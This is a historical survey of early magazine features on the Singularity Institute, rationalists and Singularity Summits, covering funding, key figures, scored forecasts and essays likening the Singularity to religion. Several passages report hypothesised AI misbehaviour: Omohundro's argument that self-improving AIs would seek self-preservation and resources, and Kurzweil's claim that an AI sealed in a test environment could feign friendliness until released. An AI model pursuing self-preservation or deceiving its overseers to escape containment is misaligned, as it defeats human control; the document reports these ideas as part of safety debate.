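# Early magazine features on rationalists and the Singularity Institute, 2007–2016

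## The people and organisations the reporters wrote about

Between 2007 and 2016, several North American magazines ran long articles about the Singularity Institute, a small California nonprofit concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence, and the people around it, many of whom called themselves rationalists. The rationalists argued on the website Less Wrong, held local meetups, paid for workshops on clear thinking, and went to conferences alongside transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. The articles were probably most general readers' first encounter with these people and their ideas.

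The institute took its name from the Singularity, a predicted point when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes unforeseeable. People at the same conference could use the word for quite different expectations, and the articles are hard to follow without knowing which one a speaker meant.

### Two versions of the Singularity

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea of the singularity its modern form in a 1993 lecture at a NASA-sponsored symposium. According to *The Intelligent Universe*, a 2010 feature in the Canadian magazine *Maisonneuve*, Vinge borrowed the term from mathematics and physics, where it marks a point beyond which known laws do not hold. He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly afterwards.

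Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for a reading machine for the blind and for music synthesizers, made the word "singularity" famous. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* argues from the history of technology that progress is exponential, because each generation of tools helps people build the next one faster. People underestimate what is coming, it says, because they expect the future to change at the pace of the recent past. If the curve holds, machines will overtake human intelligence within decades, and Kurzweil expects people to merge with them. In Sam Frank's summary in the Harper's article *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (2015), humans blend with their machines and upload their minds into them around 2045, and artificial intelligences take over technological development. Kurzweil's view has barely changed since. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* reports that his latest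 book still treats the event as a merger and puts it some time in the 2040s.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute, had a different event in mind, in which a program becomes good enough at AI research to improve its own source code. The improved program is better at making improvements, so it makes more, and the process may continue unchecked until the system is far more intelligent than any human. Nothing in this process gives the system decent goals. The standard illustration, which Frank credits to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a superintelligence whose top goal is making paperclips. It bears people no malice but could use their atoms to make paperclips.

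Yudkowsky's answer was Friendly AI, his term for a self-improving AI whose goals are safe for humanity. The goals have to be right from the start, which Singularitarians liked to explain with a story about Gandhi that Maisonneuve retells. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want anyone killed. A machine would likewise have a reason not to rewrite the values it begins with, whether they are good or bad.

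Kurzweil was making a cheerful forecast, while Yudkowsky was warning that work was needed. They argued about it in public. According to Maisonneuve, Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil from the audience at futurist events whether the Singularity was good or bad and what anyone could do about it, and got no answer.

In September 2007, Yudkowsky divided ideas about the Singularity into three schools. "Accelerating Change" holds that change follows an exponential curve, "Event Horizon" that the future becomes unpredictable past a certain point, and "Intelligence Explosion" that intelligence improves itself in a loop. LessWrong's reference entry on the term attributes these schools to Kurzweil, Vinge and the British mathematician I. J. Good, respectively. The first two are hard to reconcile, because anyone who trusts smooth curves can date the Singularity and describe life after it, which Vinge's version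 rules out. Frank noted that people who study AI had no consensus on whether an intelligence explosion was possible, or on whether a team of rationalists was the best defence against one.

### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the published history of the institute, now called MIRI, the founders originally wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that such a machine would not automatically share human values, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. Today it argues that AI development should stop until someone has solved it. Maisonneuve names the programmer Tyler Emerson as Yudkowsky's co-founder, which does not match the institute's account. Emerson introduced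 the institute's first two conferences a few years later.

Those conferences were the Singularity Summits, which gave reporters an easy introduction to the subject. The institute started them in 2006 with Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, a PayPal co-founder and early Facebook investor. The first took place at Stanford University, and later ones moved between the San Francisco Bay Area and New York. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, an archive of the talks, describes about 25 speakers over two days and audiences of more than 800. Speakers at the first Summit included Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, but also the environmental writer Bill McKibben and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The 2010 programme included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind that year. Speaking at a Summit did not amount to endorsing the institute, though readers could easily miss this in a brief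 conference scene.

From 2006, while the Summits were drawing crowds, Yudkowsky published a long series of blog posts on cognitive biases, probability, quantum mechanics, morality and AI. Readers called them the Sequences, and in 2009 they became the core of Less Wrong, where anyone could post and argue.

Luke Muehlhauser, who became the Singularity Institute's executive director in 2011, defended the years it had spent teaching strangers to think. Researchers can usually run an experiment, find out they were wrong and correct themselves. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser argued that with an intelligence explosion they would have to make the right predictions before any experiment was possible, so ordinary human bias became a safety problem. The institute's writing also brought in people who then gave money or came to work on AI.

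In 2010 Yudkowsky began to serialise *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that became an unusual recruiting tool, on a fan-fiction site. In this version Harry is a scientist as well as a wizard, and tries to work out the laws of magic by experiment. Muehlhauser had not expected much of the story, but credited it with perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the money from the institute's 2011 summer fundraiser. Frank cites a 2013 survey of Less Wrong readers in which a quarter of the 1,636 respondents had found the site through the story. The respondents were on average 27 years old, and nearly nine in ten were men. Since readers chose whether to answer, the figures describe keen users better than the site's readers as a whole.

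By 2011 the institute was planning to move its teaching into a separate body, which staff called "Rationality Org" because it did not yet have a name. It became the Center for Applied Rationality, or CFAR, which has run paid workshops since 2012. Outsiders did not always treat the two as separate. The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, described CFAR as run by the institute, and Frank called it "an associated program". The two did overlap in people and ideas, and a reporter at a CFAR workshop would meet many of the same people as a reporter covering the institute.

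The institute's last change in these years was its name. In December 2012 it sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation with a campus at a NASA site, and agreed to rename itself so that people would stop confusing the two. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013. In the announcement, MIRI (2013) gave a second reason: researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded narrow or "partisan". With the conference sold and CFAR running the workshops, the institute would now do only research. Articles from before 2013 therefore use the name Singularity Institute, and later ones use MIRI.

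### Money and size

The Singularity Institute was tiny compared with the enormous ambitions these articles describe. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a group that evaluates charities, interviewed the institute's staff. His published notes (Karnofsky 2011) list four full-time employees with salaries from $36,000 to $80,000, the highest being Yudkowsky's, and a handful of fellows who received room and board and in some cases $1,500 a month. Staff put yearly spending at around $500,000. Karnofsky accepted many of the institute's controversial premises, including the danger from unfriendly AI, but doubted that it had the right team or approach. He observed that impressive people spoke at the Summits, but few of them explicitly endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out.

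Thiel was the institute's most important donor. In conversation, staff gave Karnofsky rough figures of $500,000 to $700,000 in income over the previous year, with $250,000 of it from Thiel, which would be between a third and a half. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show revenue of $914,898 for 2010, which would put Thiel's share at a little over a quarter. *SIAI—An Examination*, a Less Wrong reader's 2011 review of the tax filings, found that the institute had also relied heavily on a few large donors in earlier years, although the reader had expected many small ones. In 2007 Thiel and two others gave $323,000 between them.

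Frank wrote that annual revenue passed $1 million for the first time in 2012, and the filings bear this out:

| Year | Total revenue | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,329,419 |

About a fifth of the 2012 revenue came from selling assets, and much of that probably came from the sale of the Summit. Contributions alone were just over $1 million, so revenue would have passed that mark without the sale. It then stayed between $1.1 million and $2.4 million a year through 2016.

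Thiel's prominence in the features thus reflects the institute's finances at the time, but not those of the later organisation. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists the Thiel Foundation as a past supporter that gave $1,627,000 in total. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has given almost ten times as much.

### Who else recurs

Reporters who spent any time with this community also tended to meet Michael Vassar, Anna Salamon and Julia Galef. Vassar was the institute's president from 2009 until early 2012, when he left to start MetaMed, which sold personalised medical research. He was a fluent and startling talker, and writers quoted him at length. Salamon was a researcher at the institute, spoke about the intelligence explosion at the 2009 Summit, and later became CFAR's executive director. Galef co-founded CFAR, was its president, and spoke at the last Summit, in 2012.

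### What a magazine feature is

A feature is a long magazine article built from scenes, interviews and personal observation. A news report on a Summit would state who spoke and what they announced, perhaps in a few hundred words, and would leave the reporter out. A column gives the writer's opinion and can be written without visiting anyone. John Horgan's introduction to an interview with Yudkowsky, in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, reads like a column. Horgan begins by admitting he is astonished by "smart people who believe things I find preposterous", and a notice above the text attributes the views to him and not necessarily to the magazine.

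A feature writer has to report accurately but also chooses which evening, speaker and remark will represent the whole group, so two careful writers can portray the same group very differently. Much therefore depends on what a reporter could attend, whom they could question, and for how long. A reporter at a conference sees two days of public behaviour. Frank, by contrast, met Vassar in June 2013 and published in January 2015, after visiting the institute's office and attending a workshop and several parties.

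Ronald Bailey of the libertarian monthly Reason was early to the subject, and Lev Grossman's cover story for TIME took it to a mass readership. MIRI's archive dates the TIME story to 2010, which is the year of the Summit that Grossman attended; the story itself appeared in February 2011. Nitasha Tiku followed in The New York Observer, a weekly paper, and Jennifer Kahn in The New York Times Magazine. Essayists meanwhile wrote about the same beliefs from their desks, and their pieces stand closer to columns. The main reported articles, in order, were these:

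| Date | Outlet and writer | How the writer gathered the material |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Reason, Ronald Bailey | Attended that year's Singularity Summit in San Francisco |
| 2010 | Maisonneuve | Attended the 2009 Summit in New York and interviewed participants |
| 2011 | TIME, Lev Grossman | Attended the 2010 Summit in San Francisco and interviewed Kurzweil |
| 2012 | The New York Observer, Nitasha Tiku | Reported on a circle of rationalists in New York |
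| 2015 | Harper's, Sam Frank | Spent months among rationalists, with visits to MIRI and a CFAR workshop |
| 2016 | The New York Times Magazine, Jennifer Kahn | Took part in a CFAR workshop |

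## Reports from Singularity Summits and transhumanist conferences

Anyone who bought a ticket could report on a Singularity Summit, and the institute wanted the publicity. Emerson (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, told a futurist mailing list that the second Summit would cost only $50, instead of the usual hundreds for such an event, because the institute hoped to draw a large audience. Omohundro (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, reported about 1,000 attendees and more than 40 media outlets.

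A reporter with a ticket could hear two days of speeches, observe the crowd and perhaps talk to a speaker for a few minutes in a corridor. Some reporters used only this material, while others also asked people outside the conference about what they had heard.

### San Francisco, 2007

The San Francisco Chronicle ran a preview of the 2007 Summit the day before it opened. For *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, Abate (2007) spoke to Thiel and to Tyler Emerson, then the institute's executive director. Emerson said the institute had found Thiel, its main donor, through Christine Peterson, a nanotechnology advocate who held salons for Silicon Valley thinkers. She invited Thiel to dinner with Yudkowsky, the two got along well, and Thiel was soon helping to fund the institute, though he would not tell Abate how much he had given. Abate also called Kurzweil's book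 "the unofficial bible of this movement", a religious image that tied the event to Kurzweil's version of the Singularity.

The Associated Press sent its report to newspapers and websites around the world. The blog post *I think I saw this movie* (2007) copied the text, which explains the word "singularity" by reference to black holes and quotes Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT: "We and our world won't be us anymore." Brooks added that telling "us" from "them" would become a different sort of question, so his remark was about a blurring boundary between people and machines. Editors and bloggers gave the report different tones. GlobalSpec's *Techies Ponder Computers Smarter Than Us* (2007) passed it on under a neutral headline. China Daily's *Fear the machine* (2007) is a shortened version in which, despite the title, nobody expresses fear. HotHardware's *Holy Cow! It's A Computer.!Get In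 The Car!* attributed the event to "the slide rule/tin foil hat set".

Reason's Ronald Bailey covered the speakers' arguments at greater length. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, Bailey (2007) reported Yudkowsky's division of the Singularity into three schools and placed Kurzweil in only one. He also reported that Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, disputed the evidence for acceleration. Norvig pointed out that world economic output had grown at a steady 1.6 percent a year over the past century, and that life expectancy showed no acceleration either. Kurzweil answered that his claim was mainly about information technology, and that output figures don't account for how much better products have become.

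Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advised the institute, gave the talk that has probably had the most lasting influence. He argued that self-improving AIs would behave like perfectly rational economic agents, with drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, creativity and acquiring resources. Such an AI could compete with people for resources without disliking them. Omohundro published the argument the next year as "The Basic AI Drives", which researchers on AI risk still cite. Bailey gave the argument a full paragraph and added his own conclusion that a relentless maximiser was unlikely to be friendly to less efficient humans.

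Other speakers asked what values such a machine should have. Yudkowsky imagined the ancient Greeks building their own values into an AI, which would have blocked the abolition of slavery and rights for women. J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, made a similar point by applying the Code of Hammurabi to the Enron scandal, and proposed giving machines something like a conscience instead of fixed rules.

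Bailey was open about his politics. When James Hughes, who ran an institute for ethics and emerging technologies, suggested that perhaps only governments should own dangerous AIs, Bailey replied that governments were "superhuman psychopaths". He concluded that people should support the Singularity Institute's efforts to create a friendly AI first. His report was sympathetic, and he had already published a book defending biotechnology, but he made the institute's purpose clear, which many later articles did not.

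### New York, 2009

Horgan (2025), in *The Singularity Cult*, recalls debating Kurzweil as the "token skeptic" at the 2008 Summit in San Jose. In October 2009 the event moved to the 92nd Street Y in New York, and a weekend ticket cost $498, about ten times the 2007 price. At least five writers published substantial accounts of the two-day event. Ari Schulman posted running reports from the hall for The New Atlantis (2009). Myers (2009) covered it for Forbes in *Machine Intelligence*, and Bailey returned for Reason and wrote *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?* The science journalist Carl Zimmer, in *Can You Live Forever?*, described going as one of the "curious skeptics". His article first appeared in Playboy, and Scientific American later reprinted a version. The anthropologist Abou Farman wrote a feature that Maisonneuve published the following summer.

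| Account | Whom the writer talked to, besides listening to speeches | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The New Atlantis | People in the audience, during breaks | A movement with spiritual aims had put on a dull technical conference |
| Myers | Two hedge fund managers at lunch, and a doctoral student who had stayed away | The futurists' vision was a little horrifying but well meant |
| Reason | Nobody the article names | None stated; the article sets out the speakers' arguments |
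| Zimmer | Four scientists, mostly after the event | Kurzweil's immortality was fantasy, but some of the science deserved attention |
| Maisonneuve | Vassar, two other participants and a critic across town | The movement ignored the question of who would control the technology |

Schulman and Bailey covered Anna Salamon's opening talk differently. Schulman, who was having trouble setting up, gave it a couple of lines in The New Atlantis, calling it a "fairly standard" speech about promise and peril. Bailey, who had attended the 2007 Summit and probably knew what to listen for, heard the institute's reason for existing, the danger that smarter machines might want human matter for other purposes. At the end of his article he returned to Salamon, who compared controlling an intelligence explosion to putting a leash on an exploding atomic bomb.

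Yudkowsky gave a talk and sat on a panel that weekend, but Zimmer, Myers and Bailey don't mention him. Schulman, who wrote about him in The New Atlantis, strongly disliked him and called him condescending. Yudkowsky's talk was about the mental habits that lead people to misjudge large risks. For example, people believe that homicide kills more people than stomach cancer, and nobody can remember an extinction. He ended by asking why the country spent millions on football and so little on threats to its existence, and concluded that people are crazy. Schulman made three objections. He argued that people disagree about which threats matter, and that only politics can settle this because the answer depends on values. He also argued that human society is not as stupid as Yudkowsky suggested, and that a society that spent all its money on survival would forget what it was living for.

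The last objection is mistaken, because Yudkowsky had complained about the proportions and had not proposed spending everything on survival. The objection about values is harder to answer, and he had little time to address it in a twenty-minute talk. One reader who had followed Yudkowsky for years cited the time limit in his defense in the comments, but admitted to believing the charge of condescension a little more. On the panel, Yudkowsky said with a shrug that "it never occurred to me not to save the world". Schulman wrote in The New Atlantis that the laughter and applause were very scattered and the audience seemed uncomfortable. In the same post, Schulman judged Thiel the most charming participant.

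Kurzweil got a warmer welcome, though accounts of it differ. Myers heard "wild applause", and Zimmer saw a few people stand and clap in "awestruck slow-motion". In The New Atlantis, Schulman reported that some people tried to start a standing ovation and failed. Kurzweil appeared on both days, so they may be describing different moments. On the first day he commented on the other speakers from notes instead of giving a prepared talk, and ran twenty minutes over. Schulman compared him to a king coming down after the play to give judgement.

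Schulman based his overall verdict on what people did between the talks. They crowded round the famous speakers and asked one another where "Ray" was. Some who had known the movement only through the internet were thrilled to meet other members, while several people complained that they could not ask the speakers questions. He concluded that the organisers had copied the form of a scientific conference for an audience that wanted to discuss a cause. *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009), from a friendly futurist blog, seemed to agree. It reprinted the verdict and suggested that the organisers learn from political rallies and revival meetings.

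That religious impression may have come partly from expectation. *Calling all transhumanists* (2009), a preview dated the day before the Summit opened, told readers that the Singularity is to futurists what the Rapture, when believers are supposed to rise to heaven, is to fundamentalist Christians.

Thiel got better evidence of what the audience believed by asking for a show of hands on which of seven scenarios worried people most. Bailey, who was watching, estimated in Reason that about 30 percent chose bioterrorism, another 30 percent feared that the Singularity would take too long, and 25 percent chose a nuclear war that began between Israel and Iran. Although this was the institute's own conference, only 5 percent chose the institute's main worry, that the Singularity would happen and robots would kill everyone. Bailey's figures for all seven add up to 110 percent, so they are rough,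 but the gap is too wide for that to matter. A reporter who assumed that the organisers shared the audience's views would have badly misunderstood the institute.

The institute's problem came up on stage in an exchange that only Bailey reported in any detail. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, suggested raising a self-improving AI inside a sealed computing environment and letting it out only if it turned out to be nice. Kurzweil objected that nobody could judge the AI without looking in, and that once people looked, a much cleverer machine would notice them and could pretend to be friendly until they released it. Kurzweil is usually presented as the optimist in contrast to Yudkowsky, but this was a pessimist's argument.

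### Zimmer's second opinions

Zimmer tested what he had heard, starting with Kurzweil's record. Kurzweil had predicted in 1990 that a computer would be world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. He had also been right about wireless computing. But in 1999 he had predicted that bioengineered treatments would greatly reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease by 2009, and they had not.

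Zimmer argued that understanding does not keep pace with technical power. Swine flu was spreading through New York while Kurzweil spoke. Sequencing a flu virus had once been a colossal project but now cost a few hundred dollars, and one American programme had sequenced 4,087 of them. But New Yorkers still had to wash their hands and wait for a vaccine. Zimmer's objection is better than simple disbelief because he accepts Kurzweil's curves but denies that they measure what matters.

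Zimmer then put the speakers' ideas to working scientists. Anders Sandberg of Oxford had told the Summit that copying a brain into software might require scans with a resolution of a few nanometres. Zimmer found that the researchers doing such work had reached 160 nanometres, on a piece of mouse brain the size of a grain of rice. The neuroscientist Olaf Sporns, who maps the brain's connections, told him that transferring a person's mind to a computer was "not going to happen". Martha Farah, who studies drugs that enhance thinking, thought people were too quick to laugh at the Singularity, and that today's pills might be preparing the public for more drastic changes to the brain.

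At MIT, Ed Boyden showed Zimmer how his group used a gene from algae to make neurons respond to light. The treatment had apparently restored some sight to blind mice, which found a lit platform in a water maze almost as often as healthy mice did. Boyden hoped to treat blindness and Parkinson's disease, and did not expect healthy people to have brain implants for a long time.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, who later became a well-known critic of large language models, surprised Zimmer most. In the queue for the men's room, Marcus scoffed at a speaker's promise of humanlike AI within ten years. By phone a few days later, he said that machines smarter than people were still coming, that one of them might begin to expand its own intelligence without human help, and that it was time to plan for this. This is very close to Yudkowsky's argument, but Zimmer never told his readers that the conference's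 hosts had been making it for years.

He called Kurzweil the institute's "director". Kurzweil had joined the board, so the word was defensible, but most readers would have taken it to mean that Kurzweil ran the institute. Michael Vassar was its president.

### Farman on the politics of the Singularity

Farman's history in Maisonneuve explains who was who and presents the quarrel between Yudkowsky and Kurzweil as both a disagreement about what to do and a contest for attention. Yudkowsky complained to his mailing list that Kurzweil was using the word "Singularity" to promote the idea that progress would simply continue as before. In that kind of future, people would get luxuries such as superintelligent servants without having to do anything. Yudkowsky's version required people to work on it, so he was in effect calling for a movement. He timed a paper on Friendly AI to appear with the 2004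 film *I, Robot*.

Kurzweil then joined the institute, first as an adviser and later on its board. In Farman's reading, each needed the other, as Kurzweil gained a link to the activists and the institute gained his fame and connections. Farman adds that the institute became financially secure partly through Kurzweil's friend Thiel, which is in some tension with Emerson's story of the dinner with Yudkowsky. Both accounts may be true, since a friendship with Kurzweil does not rule out an introduction by Peterson.

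The alliance explains much of the later confusion. Yudkowsky's concerns set the institute's agenda, according to Farman, while Kurzweil drew the crowds. A reporter in the audience mostly saw Kurzweil's role.

Farman's main criticism was that Singularitarians described technology as if it developed apart from money, armies and governments. In his book, Kurzweil portrayed the US Department of Defense as an enlightened laboratory that made useful gadgets, and barely as an organisation that killed people. The institute talked of giving machines values as peaceful as Gandhi's. Farman replied that Gandhi would not be choosing those values, since the people closest to the project were Kurzweil, who advised the Pentagon's research arm, and Thiel, whose politics Farman loathed.

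Farman put some scenarios of destructive alliances between people and machines to Vassar, who dismissed them as anthropomorphism, the mistake of expecting a machine to behave like a person. Farman thought this inconsistent, since nothing could be more anthropomorphic than giving a machine human values. But the two positions are compatible, because if a machine will not be humanlike by default, its designers have to put in any human values they want it to have. Vassar's reply, at least as Farman reports it, still leaves open whose values those would be and who would decide.

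Giulio Prisco, an Italian transhumanist who had trained as a physicist, flew to New York to support the Summit although he did not believe in the Singularity. He told Farman that if people called the idea impossible or undesirable, he would just disagree with them. But he could not bear being called a naïve science-fiction fan who knew nothing of politics, because he had grown up with Marxism and knew that politics was money and power. His reply addresses the insult more than the argument, though Farman's account of him does show that the audience did not all agree.

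Farman also left the building for a rival session that the futurist Jamais Cascio was holding seventy blocks south, in the back room of a bar. Cascio had spoken at the 2007 Summit and expected intelligent machines soon, but he complained that many Singularity enthusiasts disliked the body and the mess of human relations, and so left out most of what being an intelligent social creature involves. "Software is political," he said, and general AI would be too.

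In a hallway interview at the Summit, Ben Goertzel, a researcher connected with the institute, told Farman, "I wouldn't hesitate to annihilate myself in favour of some amazing superbeing." The institute existed to keep a superintelligence from annihilating everybody, and the set speeches gave no sign that its members disagreed on so basic a point.

### Kurzweil in the foreground, 2010–2011

In June 2010 The New York Times ran a long article by Ashlee Vance, "In the Singularity Movement, Humans Are So Yesterday". Silicon Valley Watcher's *Is "The Singularity" The Elite Geeks' Version Of "The Rapture"?* discussed it the same day. Most commenters on Less Wrong were dismayed. They objected that the article conflated several ideas, gave far too much space to Kurzweil and his theories about diet, and made the Singularity look like a religion for geeks. One searched it for "Singularity Institute"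 and "Yudkowsky" and found neither. Another thought the article was better than earlier coverage because the writer had at least shown the idea some respect.

These readers supported the institute and had reason to want more attention for it, but the pattern they described is easy to find elsewhere. Scienceline's *The Singularity Summit Was Near; It Has Now Come and Gone* (2009) had credited the whole event to Kurzweil's vision. One of the Less Wrong readers wondered whether the institute might have to give up the word "singularity", and another pointed out that it would then need a new name. The institute changed its name two and a half years later.

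The institute had helped to create the problem by giving Kurzweil the closing slot on the first day of the 2009 summit, where the master of ceremonies introduced him as the reason everyone was there.

Two months after the Times article, Lev Grossman of Time went to the 2010 Summit in San Francisco. His cover story (2011) begins in 1965, with a seventeen-year-old Kurzweil on a television game show playing a piano piece that a computer had composed. The story is mainly about Kurzweil and spends only a few paragraphs on the Summit. Grossman called the atmosphere "a curious blend of Davos and UFO convention". The speakers included an expert on grey parrots and the magician James Randi. Advocates of floating cities handed out pamphlets, and visitors chatted with an android. After AI, people talked most about living longer.

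Grossman told Time's readers that the Singularity was "a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth" rather than a fringe idea. He explained I. J. Good's intelligence explosion correctly and reported a dissenting talk by the biologist Dennis Bray, who argued that living cells can take on too many states for digital machines to match. He also included Kurzweil's reply to critics, which was that they underestimate exponential growth and that he does not underestimate the complexity of the brain.

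Grossman's Time article covers the prospect of living forever but mentions the danger from AI only in passing. It gives the institute very little space, mentioning its conference, its connection with Thiel and, in one sentence, its aim of making AI friendly. It does not mention Yudkowsky or Vassar, though Vassar was outspoken at the time. Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* quotes him as saying that everyone would either be "killed by robots" or "live forever". Below the quote is an excerpt from The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds*, which opens at that Summit's reception.

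Grossman, Zimmer and Myers do not describe anything the institute's staff did between conferences. Zimmer visited a laboratory at MIT but not the institute. A reporter who watched only the talks could not tell how few people the institute employed, or ask them whether they were making progress.

### The last Summit and the conferences around it

By October 2012, a two-day pass to the Singularity Summit cost $795. The Verge, a technology website, published a long report on that year's Summit, the institute's last, and the Lifeboat Foundation reposted the report's opening scene. Ben Popper apparently wrote it, since R. U. Sirius, a veteran writer on technology and counterculture, recalls meeting him at the Summit when Popper was reporting for The Verge.

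The Verge's report opens with CFAR's president, Julia Galef, in front of a huge picture of a dying android from *Blade Runner*. Galef compared people to the android, because science had taught them that they were machines for copying DNA, yet they still felt that their lives had meaning. The reporter was struck that an audience of people who worked with data, such as engineers, financial analysts and defence contractors, kept drifting towards such questions. The report noted the rationalists, whom earlier conference coverage had largely missed. Mic's *Human Immortality*, on the same weekend, led with the familiar promise that everyone would live forever.

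Popper did not conclude that the institute was an apocalyptic cult, though he thought it used fear to win support. One Less Wrong reader wondered how many people would remember a week later that the sentence about the cult had contained a "didn't". Such a denial introduces the idea to people who had never thought of it, but it also answers a question that many readers would have had anyway.

Transhumanists also held their own conferences, where the institute was one interest among many. The New Atlantis covered the H+ Summit at Harvard in June 2010, where several dozen speakers had about ten minutes each. The New Atlantis (2010) described most of them as rushed and unprepared, and said the official theme, the citizen scientist, got very little attention. A later New Atlantis post noted that far more women spoke there than at the previous Singularity Summit, which had only one female speaker.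 Ronald Bailey, who reported on the Singularity Summits for Reason, was by then also taking part in the arguments he covered. At Harvard he discussed why a movement for enhanced humans found it hard to form political coalitions when no enhanced humans yet existed.

The Global Future 2045 congress, held in New York in June 2013, emphasised immortality more than any Summit had. Its organiser, the Russian media entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov, wanted to move human minds into artificial bodies by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. The congress matters to the history of these features mainly because Sam Frank of Harper's met Vassar there and followed him out of the conference hall.

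### The forecasts in 2026

Conference speakers like to give dates, and reporters like to print them. Several have now fallen due.

| Forecast | Reported by | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur: AI "almost certainly" within ten years, quite likely within five | Bailey, 2007 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil: a $1,000 laptop with enough computing power to simulate a brain within 15 years | Bailey, 2007 | Hard to score, as estimates of the power needed vary enormously |
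| Sandberg: software copies of human brains in 20 years | Reason, 2009 | Not yet due, and very unlikely |
| Henry Markram, a neuroscientist: a complete virtual human brain in about ten years, he hoped | Time, 2011 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil: the human brain reverse-engineered by the mid-2020s | Time, 2011 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil: computers with human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s | Time, 2011 | Not yet due, and much more plausible than it was |

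Kurzweil's forecast for machine intelligence has thus held up far better than his forecast for brain science, although he expected advances in brain science to help produce machine intelligence. Engineers got most of the way there by training large neural networks on enormous quantities of text, without having to work out how the brain works. Trends in computing power were a good guide to what would become possible, but not to how engineers would achieve it.

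In 2011 Grossman wrote that existing AI systems "don't make conversation at parties." That was fair at the time but is now plainly out of date. Chatbots talk fluently about almost any subject, and more than a billion people use AI. Grossman also listed driving cars and writing books among the abilities a truly intelligent machine would need, and machines now do both. They have also solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Whether this already amounts to human-level intelligence depends on how much weight one gives to open-ended work, where they are less reliable.

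The sceptics in these articles also have a mixed record. Marcus was right to reject the promise of humanlike AI by 2019. Ariel Rabkin, the Berkeley doctoral student whom Myers quoted, was right that researchers were then "nowhere close". But Rabkin also cited as evidence that no colleague had ever mentioned the Singularity, which turned out to be a poor predictor of what followed. The doubters have done better on medicine, since nobody has found a way to stop ageing or to move a mind into a machine.

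After the Summit, Zimmer phoned Sporns, who had not spoken there, to check the claims made there. Sporns told him that uploading a mind was ridiculous, but that building machines with something like human thought was only a matter of time. He gave no date, and he expected engineers to learn how to do it from the brain.

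## Essays that called the Singularity a religion or a cult

Between 2008 and 2014, several essayists treated the Singularity's resemblance to religion as a reason not to believe the forecasts. Reporters who compared a Summit to a revival meeting were mostly describing the mood. The essayists worked mainly from books and published claims, and wrote far more about Kurzweil than about the Singularity Institute.

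These essays also tended to mix two charges that need different evidence. A writer can argue that a belief resembles a religious one by comparing what the two sets of believers expect, but to argue that a group is a cult, the writer has to find out how it treats its members, for example whether they may disagree with the leader and what happens if they leave.

### Where "rapture of the nerds" came from

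The essays usually compared the Singularity to the Rapture, a comparison futurists had already made as a joke. Williams (1999), reviewing books for the business magazine Red Herring in *On our way to the technorapture*, reported that the Extropians, an early group of transhumanists, spoke jokingly of "the technorapture". One of the books, by the journalist Alex Heard, described life-extension enthusiasts alongside a Mississippi cattle breeder whose herd might supply the perfect red heifer that a rebuilt Temple in Jerusalem would require. Heard noticed that many of the end-time believers were hopeful because they thought the world was getting worse, while the life-extension enthusiasts were hopeful because they thought it was getting much better.

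Most people credit the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod with the version of the phrase that lasted. *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, Shalizi's review of MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*, quotes it as "the Rapture for nerds". A character in the novel uses the phrase to mock people who have left their bodies for machines. The joke is less dismissive in context, because those people really have become superhuman.

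The science-fiction writers Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross titled a book *The Rapture of the Nerds*. Craphound's *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)* (2004), an entry on Doctorow's website, says they "nicked" the phrase from MacLeod. Stross later said in an online discussion, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), that MacLeod had told him it came from somewhere else. Stross could not remember where, so the person who coined it is unknown.

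In Gizmodo's *Kiss My Singularity, Says Author Rudy Rucker*, the novelist calls the label "a defensive move", a way to avoid the subject by painting believers as maladjusted losers who want the world to change so that they can fit in. People can use a joke like this without having any view about computers, which probably helped it spread.

### The essays

IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the largest professional body for electrical engineers, devoted its June 2008 issue to the Singularity. The issue opened with *Waiting for the Rapture*, an essay by Glenn Zorpette, one of the magazine's editors. Zorpette began by observing that people in every culture have longed to escape death. Many singularitarians, he wrote, expected to upload their minds into computers within a few decades and never die. He thought they misunderstood neuroscience and extrapolated wildly, but it bothered him most that they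 predicted the necessary breakthroughs in a period "so conveniently short" that they themselves might be saved.

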